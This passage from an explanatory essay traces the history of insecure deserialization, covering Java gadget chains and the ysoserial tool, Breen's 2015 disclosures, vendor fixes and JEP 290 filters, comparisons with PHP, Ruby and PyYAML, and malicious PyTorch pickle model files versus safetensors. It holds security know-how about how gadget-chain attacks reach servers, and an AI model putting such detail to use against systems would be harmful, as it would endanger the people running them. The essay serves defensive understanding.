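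In its notice, VMware provided a fix and advised users to eventually stop exchanging serialized objects with clients they could not trust, warning that the practice could cause vulnerabilities outside Spring too. This accurate warning from a major Java company came four years before Breen's post. But it appeared in a notice about two products, and people who installed the new versions probably thought they had dealt with the problem.

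Another flaw was in Commons FileUpload, a library that helps websites accept files. According to Red Hat's *RHSA 2013:1428* (2013), one of its classes mishandled a special character in file names. An attacker who sent a server a serialized object of this class could write any content to any location where the server program could write. The flaw became public on 15 October 2013, according to GCVE's *CVE-2013-2186* (2013). Here too, the developers could fix the flaw by changing only the affected class.

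### "Marshalling Pickles"

Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence, who worked at the chip company Qualcomm according to SecurityWeek, presented *Marshalling Pickles* at the AppSec California conference on 28 January 2015. Marshalling is another word for serialization, and "pickles" refers to Python's pickle format. The talk covered attacks on Python and Ruby programs as well as Java ones.

The two researchers also released ysoserial, a collection of ready-made gadget chains for Java. According to their page for the talk, a user picks a chain and supplies a command, and the tool produces the serialized bytes. The user doesn't need to understand the chain. The first version had chains for Commons Collections, Spring and Groovy, a programming language that runs on Java.

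In a later talk, *Deserialize My Shorts*, Frohoff and Lawrence (2016) wrote that few people noticed their work until late 2015. They acknowledged that the technique was older than their earlier talk, and named Stefan Esser's work on PHP as the earliest they had found.

### What the November post added

On 6 November 2015 Breen published working attacks on WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins and OpenNMS. The first three are application servers, which run companies' Java programs. Jenkins builds and tests software, and OpenNMS monitors networks. The attacks needed no password and worked on the newest versions. Breen complained that none of the products had a patch, although the code for such attacks had been public for more than nine months.

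Breen thought people had ignored the January talk partly because nobody had demonstrated how widely the flaw applied. Frohoff and Lawrence had shown that a server was vulnerable if it had the library and accepted serialized objects from strangers. But administrators still had to find out whether any of their servers met both conditions, and vendors seldom advertised either. Breen named five products that met both. He also explained how to check others by searching the installed files for one of the library's classes and watching network traffic for the bytes that begin every serialized Java object.

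Naming products also made particular companies responsible for fixing them. A customer who read that WebLogic was vulnerable could ask Oracle for a fix, whereas the January talk described a general weakness that no single company had to repair. Breen's attacks used the chain and the tool that Frohoff and Lawrence had published, so naming the products probably mattered as much as the technical detail.

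Another researcher, Matthias Kaiser, was working on the same subject as Breen. Frohoff and Lawrence's timeline credits him with a flaw in Atlassian's Bamboo on 27 October and with the WebLogic flaw on the day of Breen's post. Kaiser also gave a talk on 28 October that explained the Commons Collections chain more fully. Some of the attention would therefore probably have come even without Breen.

The danger also varied by product. WebSphere accepted the malicious objects on an administrative port that companies seldom expose to the internet, so an attacker usually had to get into the company's network first. WebLogic was easier to reach because it handled ordinary web traffic and serialized objects on the same port, so a firewall that allowed the web traffic would often allow the objects too.

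### The emergency fixes

Oracle published an alert on the Tuesday after Breen's post, with temporary instructions for protecting WebLogic, according to CIO's *Thousands of Java applications vulnerable to nine-month-old remote code execution exploit*. The Apache Commons team began work on a new version of the library. By default, version 3.2.2 did not rebuild the dangerous transformers, so upgrading protected a program against this chain unless somebody deliberately allowed them.

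Getting the new version onto every server was difficult because Java programs usually included their own copies of the libraries they used. After Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, an administrator could often protect all the programs on a machine by updating one shared copy. Breen, however, found several copies of the vulnerable Java library on a single WebLogic installation, one under a different file name. His temporary solution was to delete the transformer's class from every copy. He admitted that this was ugly and told readers to test their software thoroughly afterwards.

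Publishing the attacks before the patches gave attackers a head start over administrators. The best argument in Breen's favor is that a more discreet publication nine months earlier had failed to get the products fixed. That argument would be stronger if the vendors had known during those months that their products were vulnerable, but Breen's post doesn't establish that they did.

Frohoff and Lawrence's timeline has a dozen more entries for vulnerable or probably vulnerable software by the end of December, including products from Cisco, Symantec, VMware and McAfee, and one for PayPal in January 2016. A colleague at Qualcomm tried the ysoserial chains against the company's internal network and found previously unknown flaws in six products. Sayar and colleagues attribute a 2016 attack on San Francisco's transport agency to a flaw of the same kind.

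### Whether to blame the library or the application

Breen described the vulnerability as a flaw in Commons Collections, though he also told developers not to deserialize untrusted data. Eckenfels and Gregory countered that the library's classes were not to blame for what an application did with untrusted data, and that repairing them would not make the application safe. Carsten Eiram of Risk Based Security agreed, telling CIO that developers should check their input instead of hoping that a library would handle it safely.

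Later discoveries support Eckenfels and Gregory by showing that removing Commons Collections would not have solved the problem. By March 2016 ysoserial offered 22 types of attack, built from many different libraries, and one of them needed only classes that came with Java 7. Frohoff and Lawrence concluded that the basic flaw was unsafe deserialization, and that developers who relied on removing gadgets would never finish.

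Eiram's advice was of limited help because an application couldn't check an object until `readObject` returned it. To check class names earlier, a developer had to write a modified version of Java's object reader. Eckenfels and Gregory recommended doing this with an allowlist, but noted that it might be impossible if an application server or framework received the objects. In that case, the application's developer might not even know that the server accepted them. Java's designers deserve much of the blame because they made `readObject` accept every serializable class by default.

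The view that the library was not at fault also delayed the Apache Commons team's work on a fix. According to Eckenfels and Gregory, Frohoff and Lawrence had not thought it necessary to alert the team, since repairing one library would leave so many other gadgets. Frohoff and Lawrence were right about the cause, but an early fix would still have blocked the easiest attack on a great many servers. Some of those servers could have received the updated library before Breen published working attacks.

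### A study of the repairs

Sayar and colleagues later examined how gadgets get into libraries and how developers remove them. They tested 19 ysoserial attacks that could run commands on different versions of 14 libraries and 147 versions of Java, for 256,515 runs in total. In each run, they loaded a malicious file into a small test program and recorded whether the attack worked.

The changes that introduced the gadgets looked harmless. Developers had added a class in eight of the 14 libraries, made an existing class serializable in three, added a method in two, and made a private class public in one. The attack described above failed on Commons Collections 3.0 because Java could not serialize the self-filling table. It worked on version 3.1 because a developer had added `Serializable` to the table's class. A developer reviewing such a change would have had little chance of noticing that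 it completed a chain through several other classes.

Developers had patched eight of the libraries and left six (43%) unpatched. The paper gives the unpatched share as 37.5%, which is six out of 16. Some patches were accidental, since developers had removed or changed a class for other reasons.

Gadgets stayed in the libraries for almost six years on average, and for 11 years in Commons Collections. This suggests that a library can contain a usable gadget for years without anyone noticing. Sayar and colleagues take it as a sign that practitioners pay too little attention to the problem, but the figures are weak evidence for that, because nobody had published the chains for most of those years. The developers of Commons Collections started on a fix within days of Breen's post.

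The researchers also looked at vulnerable applications. They could establish how developers had responded to 58 publicly listed flaws:

| Response | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Switched off serialization or deserialization | 11 |
| Added an allowlist of classes | 11 |
| Added a list of forbidden classes | 10 |
| Added checks to particular classes | 8 |
| Upgraded a library | 7 |
| Restricted access to a network port | 4 |
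| Switched off a network protocol | 3 |
| Did nothing, because the product had reached the end of its life | 3 |
| Changed a setting | 1 |

Only the first two responses, which account for 22 of the 58 flaws, protect against gadgets that nobody has found yet. A list of forbidden classes or an upgraded library blocks the known chains and may need updating when somebody publishes a new one. This happened to Atlassian, which fixed one flaw in Bamboo by upgrading a library, then had to add lists of allowed and forbidden classes after a second flaw. Closing a port can protect a server well, but the flaw returns if somebody later installs the same program with the port open.

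### Filters in Java 9 and Java 17

Java's developers responded with a way to check classes before rebuilding them. OpenJDK's *JEP 290* (2016), the design document for this change, dates from April 2016, five months after Breen's post. It describes a filter that Java consults each time it is about to create an object from the incoming bytes. The shop's order system could use one like this:

```java
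in.setObjectInputFilter(
    ObjectInputFilter.Config.createFilter("shop.Order;shop.Item;!*"));
Order order = (Order) in.readObject();
```

The text in quotation marks allows two of the shop's own classes, and `!*` rejects all others. If the bytes name a transformer from Commons Collections, Java stops before creating it. A filter can also limit the size of the data, which helps against files meant to use up memory.

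Java 9 included filters for incoming serialized data. Oracle's *Filter Incoming Serialization Data* reports that the company also added them to Java 6, 7 and 8 in January 2017. PyTorch came out that month, fourteen months after Breen's post, and its loading function had no such filter.

JEP 290 explicitly leaves each application to choose which classes to accept, so a program that sets no filter generally still accepts any class. PHP's developers had made the same compromise with `allowed_classes`.

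Writing an allowlist can also be hard. Sayar and colleagues studied ten real applications and found that all of them declared some of their data with very general types, such as a list that could contain any object. Someone reading the code could not tell which classes the program needed, and an allowlist that covered every possibility would also let the gadgets through. This is a serious obstacle to writing filters automatically. Developers who know their own program have less trouble, but they may have left the company or forgotten how the code works.

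A programmer also had no easy way to set different filters on streams that libraries opened. Java 17 improved this in 2021 with JEP 415, as Inside Java's *Serialization Filters* (2021) notes. An application can now supply a function that chooses a filter for every incoming stream, including those its libraries open. OpenJDK's *Implement Context-Specific Deserialization Filters* leaves the choice to the application's developer on the grounds that the developer is in the best position to understand how the application's parts work. This is less true of a large product assembled from other people's code than of a company's own order system.

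### Oracle's verdict on serialization

In 2017 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a list of the ten most serious web-security risks, ranked insecure deserialization eighth, according to Thoma's *Insecure Deserialization*. In 2021 OWASP made it part of a broader category covering failures to protect the integrity of software and data.

In May 2018 Mark Reinhold, the chief architect of Java at Oracle, called serialization "a horrible mistake in 1997" and said that some of his colleagues had opposed it at the time. ADTmag's *Removing Serialization from Java Is a 'Long-Term Goal' at Oracle* (2018) reports his rough guess, made in a question-and-answer session, that serialization had played a part in at least a third of all Java vulnerabilities, and perhaps more than half. Reinhold wanted to remove the feature eventually but gave no date. He also said that people were still running servers with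 unprotected ports that accepted serialized objects.

OpenJDK's 2019 design note criticizes Java's serialization for bypassing class constructors, where programmers usually put their checks. Serialization copies values straight from the bytes into the object, so it can create objects that the programmer thought were impossible. The note also criticizes the original goal of rebuilding any group of objects in full working order. Most programs only need to store data or send it to another program, and the note proposes that a new system should support "serialization of data, not objects."

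According to the note, JSON is not a complete solution, because a program still has to turn the JSON into objects and could bypass their constructors while doing so. It proposes that classes explicitly define how to take their objects apart and rebuild them, with the usual checks.

Some programmers wanted to keep the old system. In the mailing-list discussion of *Towards better serialization* (Goetz, 2019), Brian Goetz, a Java architect at Oracle, described them as people who liked the convenience and had never suffered an attack. He understood the appeal but blamed it for the system's problems. He also agreed with another participant that the old system worked well when the same code wrote and read the data in a controlled environment. As a compromise, he suggested that Java disable the old system by default and let programs turn it back on with a long option containing the words "unsafe"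 and "yes-i-know". In October 2024 he and his colleague Viktor Klang were still presenting ideas for a safer design, in a talk called *Serialization: A New Hope*.

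## How the machine-learning case compares with PHP, YAML and Java

PyTorch, PHP, Ruby, PyYAML and Java each had a standard loading function that would build almost any object the bytes described. All of them now offer a more limited way to load. But attackers reached their victims in different ways, and some of the fixes took much longer than others.

The table shows the number of years from the first public demonstration to a safe default, rounded to the nearest year. Where there is still no safe default, the count runs to December 2026. For PyTorch, it starts with Trail of Bits' attack on model files. For PyYAML, it starts with the first release, because the manual already explained the danger.

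| | PyTorch files | PHP `unserialize` | PHP phar archives | Ruby's YAML loader | PyYAML | Java |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who supplies the bytes | Whoever published the model | A website's visitor | A visitor who uploads a file | A website's visitor | Whoever wrote the settings | Anyone who can reach the server |
| Must the victim act? | Yes, by loading the file | No | No | No | Depends on the program | No |
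| Does the attacker need gadgets? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| First public demonstration | March 2021 | November 2009 | August 2018 | January 2013 | May 2006 (manual) | January 2015 |
| First protected option | Late 2022 | December 2015 | November 2020 | May 2013 | May 2006 | January 2017 |
| Safe default | January 2025 | None | November 2020 | May 2021 | October 2021 (caller must choose) | None |
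| What the new default broke | Whole models, files with NumPy arrays | – | Almost nothing | Parts of Rails and Ruby's standard library | Every call that named no loader | – |
| Years to the option | 2 | 6 | 2 | Under 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Years to the default | 4 | None after 17 | 2 | 8 | 15 | None after 12 |

### What the intervals can show

By this count PyTorch's developers were fairly quick, and only the repair to phar archives took less time. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. When PyTorch came out in January 2017, a working pickle exploit had been public for more than 14 years. Counting from that release, the protected option took six years and the safe default eight, the same as for Ruby.

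The other starting dates are just as debatable. MITRE's *CWE-502*, the entry on insecure deserialization in a public catalog of software weaknesses, lists an April 2010 conference talk on attacking Java's serialized messages. Counting from that talk, Java's filters took seven years instead of two. Esser had published memory flaws in PHP's `unserialize` in 2004, which would make PHP's interval 11 years, though those flaws did not involve gadgets. Specialists also disagree about the starting date for pickle. Kellas and colleagues write that people have publicized its dangers since 2011, nine years after Jeff Epler's exploit.

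Whichever dates are used, the severity of the attacks does not explain well how quickly developers fixed the problem. Ruby's developers waited eight years to change their default, although Rapid7 had an attack tool within days and an intruder broke into RubyGems.org the same month. PHP's developers fixed phar archives in two years, and the main reason seems to be that the fix disrupted so little existing code. According to PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.0*, the change is unlikely to have broken any real application, although classes that override `getMetadata` needed a small update to avoid a fatal error. A safe default for `unserialize` or for Java would break many programs, and neither has one. PyTorch fits this pattern less well, because its developers accepted considerable breakage after only four years. Six well-known cases are also too few to establish a rule.

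The date a protected option became available is also a poor guide to its use. A WordPress contributor, chrisguitarguy, asked for WordPress to start using PHP's filter in *Add `allowed_classes` to `maybe_unserialize` When WordPress is running on PHP 7+*. The request had a patch and tests but was still awaiting review after nine years.

### Servers and downloads

An attacker can send the same request to every website, but someone who uploads a malicious model has to wait for people to choose it. This makes the attack slower and harder to notice. Website administrators keep logs of requests and can compare them with other administrators' logs. A researcher whose passwords leaked while a model was loading would have had little reason to suspect the model, especially if it worked.

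Researchers also seemed responsible for what a model file did because they had chosen to load it. PyTorch's advice to load only trusted data placed the same responsibility on the person who downloaded the file. By contrast, when a visitor's cookie ran code on a website, the site's programmers were plainly at fault, because nobody expects a website to trust its visitors.

Website owners also had a stopgap. When owners can't fix a program's code, MITRE suggests an application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the program, and rates it as moderately effective. A researcher's laptop seldom has a similar filter for downloads. The nearest equivalent is the model hub's scanner, which the researcher doesn't control.

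### An attack with little left to discover

Attackers targeting PHP and Java programs had to find classes that would do harm when chained together. *FUGIO* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that generates such attacks on PHP programs automatically, because building one often takes sophisticated work. Anyone who found a new chain in a popular library could present it at a conference and add it to a collection such as ysoserial.

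Security researchers had much less to find in pickle than in PHP or Java. An attacker needed no gadgets, and the same few lines of code worked in 2002 and twenty years later. This probably made the flaw less attractive to study, but it can't be the whole explanation. Marco Slaviero found enough in pickle for a Black Hat talk, and programmers argued for years about PyYAML's loader, which needed no gadgets either.

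Restricted loaders make pickle more like Java, because under a policy such as PickleBall's, an attacker can call only the functions that a library's models need. Kellas and colleagues compare the attacks that remain possible to older ones that reuse a program's standard C functions, and they knew of no such attack on models. Finding one would take skill, so researchers now have more reason to look for one.

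### Who had to fix it

Oracle was responsible for fixing WebLogic because it was Oracle's product. The vulnerable program that loaded a model file, by contrast, was often a researcher's own short script, and the function it called worked as documented.

The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6 gives advice on using the library safely and states that the risks covered in that advice are not vulnerabilities in PyTorch. One of them is loading an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False`, which the policy says "MUST never be done". A flaw that let files run code under `weights_only=True` had the same effect on the victim, but it got an advisory and a fix. The GitHub Advisory Database entry explains that everyone knows `weights_only=False` is unsafe, but PyTorch's documentation had called `weights_only=True` safe. Before 2022, PyTorch's developers had not called any setting of `torch.load`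 safe, so an attack on it did not break any promise they had made.

PHP's developers reasoned similarly when they stopped treating bugs in `unserialize` as security bugs. Heelan suspected that they did so partly because they were tired of the function, which he called "a bottomless pit of bugs". Ruling a known danger out of scope saves maintainers a lot of work, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

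A flaw in a product can still get an official vulnerability listing if a malicious model file exploits it. MITRE's examples of real flaws include a platform for managing AI models that ran code from a pickled object in a model file. A library's default behavior can also be listed. Alex Gaynor got PyYAML's listed in 2018, and CERT/CC listed Keras's loading flaw despite Google's objections. Somebody could have tried to get `torch.load` listed too.

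### Checkpoints that people keep for years

Serialized data on a server is often short-lived. An order that one Java program sends to another exists as bytes for a fraction of a second, and a company that runs both programs can change the format at both ends.

People keep checkpoints for years, and whoever made an old one may have moved on. Python's developers had also led users to expect old files to open. In 2003, van Rossum and Peters noted that every Python release so far could read pickles from all earlier releases.

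PyTorch's developers could fix the loader but not existing files. Their new default protected anyone who upgraded, even from malicious files uploaded years before. But it also blocks some harmless files, and converting one may require someone to load it without protection, which the change was meant to prevent.

### Did machine-learning developers repeat the mistake?

PyTorch's developers were saving tensors with pickle by August 2016, more than three years after the Rails flaw and nine months after Breen's post. They may have known about the mistake web developers had already made and decided that it did not apply to them.

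The best evidence that they made such a decision comes from a part of PyTorch's policy that has nothing to do with model files. PyTorch's tools for spreading a training job over several machines accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work they receive, so anyone with access to the network can run code. The policy states this openly, explains that the tools leave out authorization and encryption for speed, and restricts them to internal networks. Pyro and WebLogic had security problems with much the same arrangement. PyTorch's maintainers understood the danger and assumed that everyone on the cluster was trustworthy, which turned out to be false at ByteDance.

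The policy also states that running untrusted models "is equivalent to running untrusted code". TensorFlow's policy uses almost the same words, so one project probably borrowed them from the other. However, the policy dates from 2025, so it doesn't show what PyTorch's developers thought in 2016. The early forum thread about their choice of pickle never mentions security, and the first clear sign that they knew of the danger is the January 2020 warning.

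Before he worked in machine learning, Elhage looked at the field's use of pickle with "horror (and, to be honest, disdain)". Ignorance of the danger can't explain his later, milder view, since he had published a pickle exploit himself. He is only one person, though, and he came to machine learning as a security-minded engineer.

Ordinary users were less likely to see the lesson in a form they would recognize. MITRE's entry dates from July 2006 and has two worked examples. In one, a Java program loads a button from a file that an attacker may have replaced. In the other, taken from Elhage's 2011 post, a network service unpickles a login token. The Java example is quite close to loading a checkpoint, but a biologist with a downloaded model would hardly have noticed the resemblance. The entry now lists AI as an area where the weakness is often prevalent. MITRE probably added this in December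 2025, when it last revised the list of affected technologies.

"Repeated" therefore describes many users fairly, but it is a doubtful description of PyTorch's maintainers, at least from 2020 on. Their judgment was reasonable for a team's own files, but they kept to it long after people had begun using the same function to load strangers' files.

### Formats no more powerful than the task

In December 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, proposed a general rule for choosing formats. They start from the fact that a program which reads input accepts some sequences of bytes and rejects others. They treat the acceptable sequences as a language in the mathematical sense, and rank languages by the machine needed to recognize them:

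- For a format with fixed-length fields, a machine with a fixed number of states is enough.
- JSON allows brackets inside brackets, so the machine also needs a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open.
- The most powerful formats can express any computation and need a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. No method can then decide for every possible input whether it is valid.

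In their view, an attack is a program written as input, which the victim's own input-handling code runs. The more that code can compute, the more the attacker can do. They conclude that computing power is a privilege, like permission to read a file, and that designers should give the sender of a file as little as the job allows. They call this principle "Starve the Turing Beast".

A file that only has to hold tensors can use a very limited format. In the safetensors version of the small two-layer model, the first layer has 2 × 4 weights of 4 bytes each, or 32 bytes in total. The header places them between positions 8 and 40, which is also 32 bytes. A loader can make this comparison for every tensor before it uses any of them, and reject the file if one doesn't match. It can't check an arbitrary function call in a pickle this way, because the effect depends on what the function does.

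The rule allows more powerful formats for harder tasks. A checkpoint with the optimizer's nested tables needs something like JSON, and a whole model with a researcher's own functions needs access to code. PyTorch's developers used pickle for everything, so people who only wanted to share weights also took on the risks of sharing programs.

When a powerful format is already in use, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining a small, safe subset of it and accepting nothing else. They were writing about SQL, the database query language, but PyTorch's restricted loader does the same with pickle. They also warn about two programs interpreting the same bytes differently. In one example, browsers read different website names from the same security certificate, which an attacker could exploit to impersonate a bank. A model scanner and a model loader can also interpret the same file differently, as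 happened with the broken pickles on Hugging Face.

Ranking formats by the computational power needed to parse them fits model files imperfectly. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) notes that a format needs a more powerful parser than JSON does if a value in one part determines how to read another, as a length field does. Safetensors files begin with a length, so a strict application of the ranking would place the format above JSON, even though the checks are simple arithmetic.

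Pickle's danger, by contrast, comes from the Python functions its instructions can call. The instructions themselves, which Slaviero described, are far weaker than a Turing machine. A format with only two commands, one to load the weights and one to delete every file, would rank lowest in computational power and still be dangerous. Even JSON, which Sassaman and colleagues recommend, carried compiled code when Keras used it to store Lambda layers.

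The argument works better if a format's power includes everything a file can make the loader do, which is closer to how Kellas and colleagues compare formats. PyTorch's policy now ranks the options similarly. It describes safetensors as the safest and most restricted option, and says `weights_only=True` is secure as far as the developers know but has a much larger attack surface.
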